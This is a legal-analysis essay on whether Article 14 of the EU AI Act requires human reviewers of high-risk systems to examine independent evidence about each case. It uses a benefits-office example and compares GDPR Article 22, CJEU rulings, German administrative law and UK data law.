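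Effet utile favours a reading of Article 14 on which reviewers can actually catch errors, but it doesn't establish that they must see the payslip. A case handler with only the output and an explanation can still catch an implausible April wage of 140,000 euros, so the narrow reading gives the article some effect. Proportionality, the other principle, counts against expensive checks where little is at stake.

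### The argument against it

Article 14's list is detailed enough to include a stop button, and lawmakers could easily have added an ability to examine the facts of the case. The omission means more if they intended the list to be complete. The list opens with the words "For the purpose of implementing paragraphs 1, 2 and 3", which a court could read as introducing either a complete list or a partial one. Sterz and colleagues call it "a loose collection of items" and say that it isn't enough to determine whether oversight is truly effective in specific cases. If their description is right, the omission is fairly weak evidence that lawmakers wanted to exclude access to the facts.

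The qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" is a bigger obstacle to a universal duty to supply independent evidence. Sterz and colleagues conclude from it that providers won't have to implement every listed measure fully in every system. If even the listed abilities aren't always required, an unlisted one can hardly be compulsory for every flag in every office. I don't see how Article 14 could impose a universal duty, but it could impose a more limited one, for example when an office is about to stop someone's benefit and a payslip would take five minutes to obtain.

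Point (a) refers to the system's own operation, and a system that processes a false figure correctly has not malfunctioned. On a strict reading, then, the bakery worker's flag contains no anomaly, dysfunction or unexpected performance to detect. Any reply to that reading has to come from paragraph 2 and the recital.

The objection I find hardest to answer is that if Article 14(4) contained a duty to supply evidence about each case, the duty would fall on a party that can't perform it. Article 14(4) governs how the provider supplies the system to the deployer. The provider here is a software company that has never seen the bakery worker's payslip and has no power to ask for it, while the deployer, the benefits office, has her file and the authority to make inquiries.

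But Article 14(3) allows two types of oversight measure, those that the provider builds into the system and those that it identifies for the deployer to carry out. The company could therefore specify that a case handler must check a payslip before confirming any flag that depends on a single employer's return. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's text, requires the instructions for use to describe the oversight measures, and Article 26 requires the office to take appropriate steps to follow those instructions when it uses the system.

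So the objection shows that the provider needn't produce the payslip, but someone may still have to arrange for one. It also reveals an awkward division of work, since the provider has to choose the measures before the system is on the market, when it may know little about what the office keeps in its files. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, name the split of oversight duties between providers and deployers as one reason the Act only partly delivers the fairness people expect from human oversight.

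A provider could also abuse the arrangement by simply writing "Independently verify every flag before acting" in the manual, which would shift the blame for any mistake to the office. Article 14(3) offers some protection because it requires measures left to the deployer to be appropriate for the deployer to implement. An instruction would probably fail that test if no office could follow it at the volume the system was sold to handle.

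### Support, input data and logs

The best textual basis for a reviewer's access to the file may be Article 26(2) rather than Article 14. In the European Commission's text, Article 26(2) requires deployers to choose reviewers with the competence, training and authority for the task and to give them "the necessary support". Sterz and colleagues read this paragraph as requiring epistemic access, that is, enough knowledge of the situation to see a risk and avert it. If "necessary" means necessary for effective oversight, a case handler dealing with errors in the wage register needs a payslip, or time to call the employer. This reading places the duty on the deployer, which is able to fulfil it. However, "support" is a general word, and an office could argue that a help desk is enough.

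Articles 13 and 26 mention input data, which Article 14(4) leaves out. The instructions for use must include specifications for the input data "when appropriate". They must also state the system's expected accuracy and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. If the software company knows that employers sometimes send payroll returns twice, it should say so in the instructions. A case handler who reads this has a reason to be careful with wages that are exactly double the declared amount, but she still can't tell from the instructions whether the return in front of her is a duplicate.

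The deployer's own duty about input data, in Article 26(4), doesn't require anyone to check that an individual entry is true. It applies only as far as the deployer controls the data, and a benefits office doesn't control the tax register. Where it does apply, the data must be "relevant and sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose. A wage figure of 1,400 euros is relevant to a claim for income support even if it is wrong, and the register as a whole may represent claimants well despite containing some false entries.

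Logs help mainly after the event. *Article 12*, in the European Commission's text, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system operates. It explicitly requires logs to include input data only for remote biometric identification, where they must contain the data behind a match. A benefits system's log might record that the system produced a flag on 3 May but not the figures that led to it. If the log did include them, an investigator could later see that the system had used a figure of 1,400 euros, but not that the figure was false.

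The office must keep the logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law says otherwise. Six months could easily be too short for a benefits office. If a claimant wins her appeal after nine months and the log is gone, the office has ground truth about the case but no record of what the system processed. An office that wants to learn from appeals would have to keep its logs longer, and the requirement that the period suit the system's purpose seems to support that.

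(The available copies of Articles 12 and 26 predate the July 2026 amendments. According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, those amendments left the Act's core requirements unchanged.)

### Two people and one face

Article 14(5) sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people from a distance, for example by comparing a face on camera with a database of photographs. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

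This is the only place where Article 14 requires anyone to verify an individual output, which supports the narrow reading of the rest. Lawmakers could have written such a duty for other systems too, but they wrote it for only one type. Recital 73 calls the rule an "enhanced" requirement, which may mean that an ordinary duty to check outputs already exists for other systems. But the rule enhances the number of people who check, and we can infer little from it about what each of them has to look at.

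Suppose two officers each look at the camera image and the database photograph and agree that they show the same man. I think the wording allows this. The officers have to confirm "that identification", meaning that the two faces belong to one person, and they can judge that by comparing the images. "Separately" most naturally applies to the two people rather than to their sources, since the recital refers to separate verifications by different persons.

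The recital also allows one of the two people to be the person who operates the system. Under the recital, the checks should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it could be enough for the system to log both automatically. Article 12 requires that log to show which database the system searched, the input data that led to the match and who verified the result, but nobody has to record whether the two people looked at anything besides the faces.

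Two people who look at the same pair of images tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each officer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would confirm only 4% of false matches. If their mistakes had a correlation of 0.5, both would confirm 12%, using the earlier formula for two checks (0.2² + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8).

Searching a large database makes this worse, because the software picks out the people who look most like the image. Suppose the database holds a million people, and one in 100,000 looks so much like the blurred face that a careful officer would confirm the match. About ten innocent people would then pass the officer's check. Suppose the culprit is in the database too, and neither the software nor the officers can tell the eleven apart. A confirmed match then has only a 1 in 11 chance of being the culprit. Now suppose the officers also have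 a fact unrelated to faces, such as a phone record that places the suspect near the scene. If that fact would be true of the culprit and of one innocent person in 100, the chance rises to about 91%.

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. Face-recognition software had matched a still from the shop's security video with his old driving licence photograph. Police put the photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who picked him out, but she had seen only the video, not the theft itself. Police held Williams for about 30 hours. He was not the man in the video, and prosecutors dropped the case.

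The contractor's choice in the line-up added little evidence, because she was comparing Williams's face with the same video that the software had searched, and the software had chosen him for his resemblance to the man in it. Police hadn't checked whether he had an alibi. The contractor wouldn't count as a trained verifier under Article 14(5), but two trained officers would have faced the same problem if they had only the two images. Williams sued, and in a 2024 settlement the city agreed that its police would not arrest anyone on a face-recognition match alone, or on a line-up that followed directly from one.

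The AI Act has a rule like that, but in Article 26(10), not Article 14. When police use a system to search recorded footage, they may not make a decision with adverse legal effects on a person "based solely on the output". Two officers who have looked at the images again could claim that they relied on their own judgment as well as the output. But if that were enough, the rule would add hardly anything to Article 14(5), so the better reading is that police need other evidence. The Act doesn't specify how much.

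Article 26(10) may turn out to protect people like Williams better than the two-person rule. National or EU law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from the two-person rule where it considers the rule disproportionate, and the ban on relying solely on the output has no such exception. The ban doesn't help the bakery worker, because it covers only police use of these biometric systems. (Data-protection law uses the word "solely" more widely.)

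### How legal scholars read Article 14

Melanie Fink, a professor of European law at Leiden University, came close to asking for independent evidence in a 2021 article on the proposed Act. The Berkman Klein Center's paper cites her for the view that more effective action against automation bias may need further safeguards. The paper's example is a duty to communicate how the decision-maker considered other available information or alternative outcomes. Such a duty would require a case handler to write down what she looked at besides the flag, which would give her a reason to look at other evidence. Fink presented this as an additional safeguard, which implies that she didn't think the proposal already contained it.

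According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop*, a 2026 chapter on Article 14 organises the requirements around three markers of effective oversight: the reviewer's authority, her understanding of the system and her working environment. The second marker does not cover understanding of the case, although access to the file could fit under the working environment.

In a podcast that draws on the chapter, Fink doubts that reviewers should be checking accuracy at all. She argues that people aren't very good at double-checking an algorithm's outputs but can give those affected an "ear". Evidence would be no less important in that role. A bakery worker could bring her payslip to a hearing, for example, but the hearing would do little for her if the handler had no power to look at it.

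*Better together?* makes a related argument about empathy. In its example, a teacher asks why a student keeps failing exams and learns that the student has an undiagnosed illness or cares for siblings at home. Corrêa and colleagues value this because it lets the teacher treat the student fairly. Asking also gives the teacher facts that the grades don't contain, and a teacher who saw only a risk score couldn't make allowances for those facts.

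The purpose of oversight affects the argument for access to evidence. Corrêa and colleagues list Lena Enqvist's 2023 work among writings that see human oversight as a way to preserve human autonomy. They point out that the Act doesn't state that aim and refers to reducing risk instead. If the aim were only that a person decides, a case handler with no evidence would satisfy it every time she clicked "confirm". Since the stated aim is to reduce risk, the quality of her decisions matters, which strengthens the argument for giving her evidence.

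Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier focus on point (b) in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. They argue that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause automation bias, and they question whether the Act should require only awareness of the bias instead of regulating the risk directly. They also want technical standards to refer to the current state of research. Such standards would have to take account of the many experiments in which explanations failed to help people catch errors.

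### A regulator's guide

The most concrete official reading of Article 14 is a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA, 2025), which goes through the article paragraph by paragraph. In one example, a system proposes how much aid a family should receive, and a public official has to validate each amount using the economic and social information collected from the family.

This goes further than the list in Article 14(4), because the official sees facts about the case, but those facts may not be independent evidence. If the system calculated the amount from the same information, the official has only the input record. He could catch an amount that doesn't fit the family's recorded income, but not a false income figure.

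The guide's test for reviewers has the same limit. The guide recommends a "forced error" mode that makes the system produce some wrong outputs in a test environment. In the aid example, the system proposes an amount that doesn't fit the family's income and needs, and the official has to mark it as wrong and give the right range. This is a good way to find out whether officials read the record before they approve. But an official could get full marks and still approve every amount that is based on a false entry in the record.

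AESIA's other example, an insulin pump, shows the problem more clearly. To explain why oversight matters, the guide describes a hypothetical case in which a physical fault in the device produces wrong blood readings, the system proposes an unsuitable dose and no doctor checks it. The guide's solution is for a doctor to validate each dose using the blood readings collected by the system. If the faulty readings look abnormal, she may notice. If they look plausible, she will approve the dose, because she is checking it against the same readings that caused the mistake. She would need a separate blood test to detect the error.

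The guide relies on transparency measures for points (a) and (c) of Article 14(4), which concern understanding the system and its output. These include plain language and counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to change for the system to give a different answer. For point (b) it recommends training and the forced error mode, and for points (d) and (e) it recommends deciding how far a person must approve the system's actions or be able to reverse them. It says organisations should include the two-person rule in Article 14(5) as a procedure in their governance arrangements, but doesn't discuss what the two people should examine. Its account of the legal requirements doesn't mention access to the record or the file, although its examples assume it.

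### Standards and Commission guidance

Providers will probably consult technical standards before legal theory. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing standards for the AI Act at the Commission's request. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, authorities assume that a provider who follows it meets the corresponding requirements (a "presumption of conformity"). The draft relevant to Article 14, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. AESIA described it in December 2025 as still under development.

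According to Data Protection Report (2026), three of the standards, on risk management, cybersecurity and quality management, were available as drafts for public comment in May 2026, and most of the others were still in preparation. The oversight standard was not among the three. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties partly because standards were late. But they chose fixed dates, so the duties will apply from December 2027 whether or not an oversight standard exists by then.

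Sterz and colleagues note that even when a standard is finished, the presumption doesn't stop a court from examining whether a particular design meets the requirement of effectiveness in Article 14(1). They warn that standards could fail that examination because the list in Article 14(4) gives their drafters so little guidance. A standard that required only explanations and a stop button could be challenged on this ground wherever most errors come from false data.

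The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 concern which systems count as high-risk, so they don't answer this question. The Commission has also asked for comments on a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessments that Article 27 requires certain deployers to prepare (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). A benefits office could use its assessment to record what evidence its case handlers get, which would at least reveal any gap before anyone loses money.

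### The benefits office under each reading

The table compares two readings. Under the narrow one, the five abilities are the whole duty. Under the other, Article 14(1) is a duty to achieve a result, and reviewers must have evidence about the case if they can't reduce an important risk without it.

| | Narrow reading | Result-based reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software company | States the system's accuracy and limits, explains its scores, warns about over-reliance, and includes a way to cancel flags and stop the system | Also works out which important errors a case handler can't see on the screen, and builds in or specifies a check that would expose them |
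| Benefits office | Assigns trained staff with authority to cancel flags, follows the instructions and keeps the logs | Also obtains payslips or calls employers where the check requires it, and gives staff time to do so |
| Bakery worker's flag | The case handler confirms it, and both organisations may have complied | The case handler asks for the April payslip before the office reclaims any money, and cancels the flag |

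I think the result-based reading fits the text better. It gives the word "effectively" a meaning of its own and explains why paragraph 2 mentions risks that remain despite the other requirements. It is also compatible with proportionality, since an office could skip the payslip when five euros are at stake but require it before stopping a benefit. But a court that started from the list in Article 14(4) could reasonably reach the narrow reading, and a provider planning for 2027 can't be sure which one will prevail.

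The result-based reading doesn't always require access to a payslip. In the bakery case, the tax authority added the two April returns together, so the benefits system received only the total of 1,400 euros. If the software company found that duplicated returns caused many of its wrong flags, it could arrange to receive each return separately and show them side by side. The case handler would then see two returns of 700 euros from the same employer for the same month, and would have good reason to suspect a duplicate before she contacted anyone. Article 14(3) allows this kind of built-in measure, and it might cost less than thousands of calls to employers. It wouldn't help if the employer had sent a single, incorrect return.

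If the company's instructions contain no such check, the narrow reading allows the office to follow them and carry on, but Article 26(5) limits how long it can do so. Suppose a series of successful appeals shows that duplicated returns are producing wrongful demands for repayment. If the office then has reason to think that the system may present a risk as defined in Article 79, even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. It must also suspend its use of the system, which might cost more than asking for the payslips would have.

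## Do other laws require a reviewer to examine the facts?

Under the narrow reading of Article 14, a benefits office may comply with the AI Act even if nobody looks at the bakery worker's payslip, but it could still be breaking another law. The EU's general data protection law has restricted automated decisions about people since 2018, and some countries require public bodies to investigate the facts before they decide. Only some of these rules require someone to examine the facts of the case as well as the system's result.

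### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A demand to repay April's benefit would have such an effect. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented to it.

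Article 22 doesn't specify what a human reviewer has to examine. It restricts only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it doesn't apply if a person is genuinely involved. Europe's data protection authorities described what counts as genuine involvement in 2018 guidelines, and *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft by the Dutch authority, quotes the main points. Under the guidelines, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement", and its oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer should also have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

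"All the relevant data" could mean only the input record, but other passages in the guidelines suggest that a reviewer should look beyond it. In their example of a decision that isn't solely automated, a person considers other factors besides the system's recommendation. When someone contests an automated decision, the reviewer should also assess "any additional information provided by the data subject", the person whom the data describe. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has quoted this passage from the guidelines in its own advice. In the bakery worker's case, the additional information would be the payslip.

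The authorities could have distinguished more clearly between the record and what lies outside it. ADGM, a financial free zone in Abu Dhabi with its own data protection rules, does this by advising reviewers to consider all the input data "as well as other additional factors".

The guidelines aren't binding, and they don't require an office to request a payslip for every flag. Article 22 works more as an incentive. An office whose case handlers look at real evidence can argue that its decisions aren't solely automated. If the handlers only click "confirm", the office needs one of the exceptions and has to provide the safeguards that come with it.

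Article 5 of the GDPR deals with false entries more directly. It requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and the organisation must be able to demonstrate compliance. A wrong wage of 1,400 euros may satisfy the AI Act's rule on input data, but it is inaccurate under the GDPR. However, Article 5 lets the office decide how to keep its data accurate. The office could, for example, correct errors in its feed from the tax register without giving reviewers any new evidence.

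### When a score decides the outcome

A German lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held about her and to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors it had used or their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

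The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) rejected that division of roles in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases where the score is insufficient. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency wouldn't have to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank generally couldn't, because it doesn't have the information.

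Adding a person at the end of the process therefore doesn't necessarily take a decision out of Article 22. If case handlers confirm nearly every flag because they have nothing else to go on, the flag seems to play the "determining role" that SCHUFA's score played. The EDPS takes a similar view of what happens in practice, though it states that it isn't interpreting the law. It regards a decision as effectively automated when a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. It wants organisations to presume that a system is deciding when staff rely heavily on its recommendations.

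It's less clear how the judgment applies to a benefits office that runs its own system. The CJEU stressed that the case involved three parties, and it relied partly on the fact that one party had the information and another refused the loan. A benefits office has the information and makes the decision, so that separation doesn't exist. The office would still have to show that its handlers' involvement was meaningful.

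As with VioGén, a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether handlers draw strongly on the flag, so the office would need a record of what they looked at. The Court accepted the finding that refusals followed low scores almost automatically, so its judgment doesn't settle how much handlers would have to examine.

### Passenger data and individual review

The CJEU came closer to describing a proper review in 2022, when it ruled on the EU's directive on passenger name records in a case brought by the Belgian organisation Ligue des droits humains. Under this directive, airlines send booking data to a special unit in each member state. The unit's software compares the data with databases of wanted people and objects, and may also check it against preset criteria. If the software finds a match, an official must carry out an "individual review by non-automated means" before the unit can pass the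 result to the police or another authority.

The CJEU thought this review essential because so many hits are wrong. It cited European Commission figures for 2018 and 2019, in which individual review found that at least five out of six people identified by the software were incorrect matches. These figures show that reviewers weren't just confirming hits, but they don't measure the reviewers' accuracy, since they treat the reviewers' conclusions as correct. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, quotes the Court's view that the system's appropriateness "essentially depends on the proper functioning of the subsequent verification".

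The judgment describes what that verification has to establish:

- The reviewer must check whether the hit really concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime, with at least an indirect link to air travel.
- There must be enough to support a reasonable suspicion about that person. Otherwise, the unit may not pass on the result.
- The reviewer must look for discriminatory results, and the unit must not pass on a result if it has reason to believe that the processing discriminates.

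Member states must give reviewers clear and objective criteria for these checks, and the units must document their reviews. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authority that receives the result must give preference to the reviewer's conclusion. It also can't base a decision that seriously affects a passenger solely on the automated processing.

Establishing a reasonable suspicion about someone takes much more than understanding the software's output or confirming that it applied its criteria correctly. But the Court didn't list the sources a reviewer has to consult, and it described the booking data as unverified. Suppose an airline mistypes a passport number, and the wrong number matches a stolen passport. The booking and the database will agree, so a reviewer who sees only those two records may confirm the hit. Someone has to look at the passport itself. That could happen later,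 because the review is meant to decide who needs further examination by the authorities.

The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human intervention or review, mainly because the directive requires "pre-determined" criteria. The Court added that if nobody can tell why a program produced a hit, the individual review could become redundant and the passenger might be unable to challenge the result in court. It therefore considers explanations necessary for this kind of review, but doesn't treat them as a substitute for examining the person's case.

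### Regulators in the Netherlands and the UK

On 24 July 2025, the Dutch data protection authority published guidance on meaningful human intervention. *Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) describes it as practical help for organisations that use algorithms to assess, for example, loan or job applications. According to the Dutch government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (Digital Government, 2025), the intervention should help ensure that people decide thoughtfully, and should prevent unintended exclusion or discrimination.

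The guidance helps organisations apply Article 22 but doesn't create a new legal duty. According to its March 2025 draft, nobody had yet fully defined what makes intervention meaningful. *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), a summary of responses to the draft, reports that several respondents asked about the guidance's legal status. Respondents also wanted clearer definitions and practical examples.

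The authority has been more specific about systems that select people for checks, like the one that flagged the bakery worker. In an October opinion, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that public bodies may use automated risk selection without a specific law if they have first examined and dealt with the risk of discrimination. The selection must lead to a targeted assessment with meaningful human intervention.

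It applied this to the Dutch tax administration, the Belastingdienst, the following year. In a letter of 8 August 2025, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) asked for a plan to ensure that selection doesn't significantly affect people until meaningful human intervention has taken place. In its published response, the Belastingdienst summarised the authority's concern that such intervention didn't always follow a selection, or that the Belastingdienst hadn't been able to show that it did.

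These requirements are mostly about timing and proof. An office that suspends a benefit as soon as the system flags a claim would breach the timing rule, even if a handler checked the payslip the next day. If the office waited for the handler, it would meet that rule but would also need to show that her check was meaningful. A manual check can still go badly wrong when documents are missing, as happened with the Dutch childcare benefits model.

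The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 received royal assent in June 2025. Its rules on automated decisions came into force in February 2026, replacing Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone deciding whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics). The government can add detail through regulations.

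The new rules generally allow solely automated decisions with significant effects, with tighter limits on those involving sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act doesn't specify what evidence a reviewer must see.

The ICO's earlier advice addresses this question, but it interprets the old law. The November 2024 version of the ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* covers the role of meaningful human oversight. An older ICO text adopts the European guidelines' demand for a thorough assessment of all the relevant data, and it describes the conditions for meaningful review as similar whether a person checks every decision or only contested ones. It is still a reasonable guide to the word "meaningful", but a UK court could read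 the new Act differently.

### A duty to investigate in German law

German administrative law requires the public authority itself to find the facts. For social benefits, section 20 of the tenth book of the Social Code requires the authority to investigate on its own initiative and consider every circumstance that matters to the individual case, including those that favour the claimant. The authority decides what kind of inquiries to make and how extensive they should be.

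Lawmakers adapted the duty to automation in 2017. Section 31a allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision only if there is no reason for an official to handle the case individually. An authority that uses automated systems to issue decisions must also consider relevant facts the claimant supplies that the automated procedure wouldn't find. Section 24 of the general Administrative Procedure Act applies the same rule to most other authorities.

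This is close to a legal definition of independent evidence. If the bakery worker writes that she earned 700 euros and encloses her payslip, a German benefits office can't rely on the register alone. In the other version of her case, where she corrected her declaration by letter, the office would have to consider the letter even though nobody scanned it and the system never processed it.

Section 20 doesn't guarantee that the office will obtain a payslip or make a phone call for each flag, because the office chooses how to investigate. Claimants have to cooperate by stating relevant facts and producing documents. If they don't, the office may refuse or withdraw a benefit without further inquiries, but only after warning them in writing and giving them a reasonable deadline. The law doesn't specify which employee has to know the facts, so the office could divide the investigation among several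 people.

Under section 88 of Germany's Fiscal Code, if a tax authority uses a risk management system to decide which cases need checking, its officials must also fully examine a sufficient number of cases chosen at random. They must examine the cases the system flags, and must be able to select others themselves. The authority must regularly check whether the system is achieving its aims. A benefits office that followed these rules would find some errors in claims its system had passed, but the section applies only to taxes.

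### The claimant's right to an explanation

The bakery worker may also have a right to an explanation, which is different from the case handler's access to evidence. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on this right in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

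The Court held that she could require an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it, but it could be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result. If the company claims that the information includes trade secrets, it can't simply refuse to disclose it, as SCHUFA had, but has to give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much she may see.

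That right comes from Article 15 of the GDPR and concerns automated decisions covered by Article 22. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a human takes part. Someone affected by a decision based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article excludes critical infrastructure systems and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right.

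Article 86 depends on the definition of a high-risk system in the chapter that contains the postponed high-risk duties, but it isn't in that chapter itself. It is therefore uncertain whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

The same explanation can be much more useful to a claimant than to a case handler. The handler can't tell from "The register shows 1,400 euros for April" whether the register is right. The bakery worker knows what she earned, so she can see at once that the figure is wrong. She may also know that the bakery's software has sent returns twice before.

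For her knowledge to correct the decision, several things have to happen:

1. She has to learn what figure the office used. Article 15 gives her access to her personal data, and the European guidelines say this includes the data used to create a profile.
2. She sends the payslip and asks for a correction. Article 16 covers inaccurate data and also lets her add information to an incomplete record.
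3. Someone with authority to change the decision considers the payslip. Where the law authorises a solely automated decision, the SCHUFA judgment requires safeguards that include at least human intervention and the chance to express her view and contest the result.
4. The office corrects its own record and alerts the tax authority. Otherwise, the same figure could produce another flag next month.

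A right to contest only partly replaces evidence at the first review. As with appeals, some people never use it, and those who do may already have lost money. Robodebt showed how much harm an office can do when it makes people disprove figures it hasn't properly checked. The right works better if the office shows the claimant the figures and asks about them before it stops her benefit.

### Which rules bind the benefits office

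An organisation that will be a deployer under Article 14 may already have to comply with several of these rules. The table gives their status in October 2026.

| Rule | Status | Whom it binds | What a reviewer must examine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Applies since May 2018; the guidelines aren't binding | Public and private organisations that make automated decisions with significant effects | Not specified; the guidelines recommend all the relevant data |
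| Ruling on passenger data | Binding since June 2022 | Passenger data units and the authorities that use their results | Whether there are grounds to suspect the person, and whether the result is discriminatory |
| German Social Code, book 10 | In force | German authorities that administer social benefits | All circumstances relevant to the case, though not necessarily by one person |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Rules on automated decisions in force since February 2026 | Organisations subject to UK data protection law | Not specified; involvement must be "meaningful" |
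| AI Act, Article 86 | Uncertain before December 2027 | Deployers of most systems listed in Annex III | Nothing; it gives the affected person an explanation |

A German benefits office therefore has a duty to investigate now, whatever Article 14 turns out to mean. A private lender in Germany must comply with the GDPR but not with the Social Code. Police forces generally follow a separate EU data protection directive, which has its own rule on solely automated decisions. A UK office that uses a system only in the UK would normally be outside the AI Act.

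Article 26(3) of the AI Act leaves a deployer's other duties under EU and national law intact, so the office can't answer a complaint about a poor investigation by saying it followed the software company's instructions.

### Does this support a similar duty in Article 14?

Lawmakers can write a duty to examine the case when they want one. The passenger data directive requires an individual review of every hit, and German law requires authorities to consider facts that an automated procedure would miss. The AI Act itself requires two people to verify biometric matches and bars police from relying solely on certain outputs. The absence of any such duty from Article 14(4) therefore looks more deliberate.

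The passenger data ruling also supports the other side. The directive required an individual review without describing it in detail, and the Court derived most of the review's requirements from the directive's purpose, fundamental rights and the high rate of false hits. The Court could interpret "effectively" in Article 14(1) in a similar way. If a benefits system produced five wrong flags for every right one, it would be hard to call oversight effective if reviewers could not tell them apart.

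The case differs in important ways, though. The directive already told someone to review each hit, so the Court was describing an existing duty. The Court was also deciding whether mass collection of travel data could be lawful at all, and it interpreted the directive strictly to keep it compatible with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. That reasoning would apply more strongly to a public benefits office than to a private company, because the Charter mainly binds EU institutions and member states when they apply EU law.

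Corrêa and colleagues cite the passenger data and SCHUFA rulings together as linking human intervention to fairness. The passenger data ruling is much stronger support on the narrower question of what a reviewer must examine. SCHUFA establishes when a score counts as a decision, and it would apply equally if the bank's staff had every relevant document and ignored them all.

*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that neither law deals adequately with the quality of human oversight, and calls for organisations to assess continuously and rigorously whether human control works. Neither law specifies what evidence reviewers need to see, which supports the paper's criticism.

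On balance, the other laws make it harder to argue that Article 14 requires reviewers to investigate every case. They give more support to the limited duty described earlier, under which reviewers must have evidence where they otherwise couldn't reduce an important risk. Even without such a duty, a software company that sells to German benefits offices has a practical reason to provide for this evidence. The law requires its customers to consider the claimant's payslip, so a system with nowhere to record one would make their job harder.
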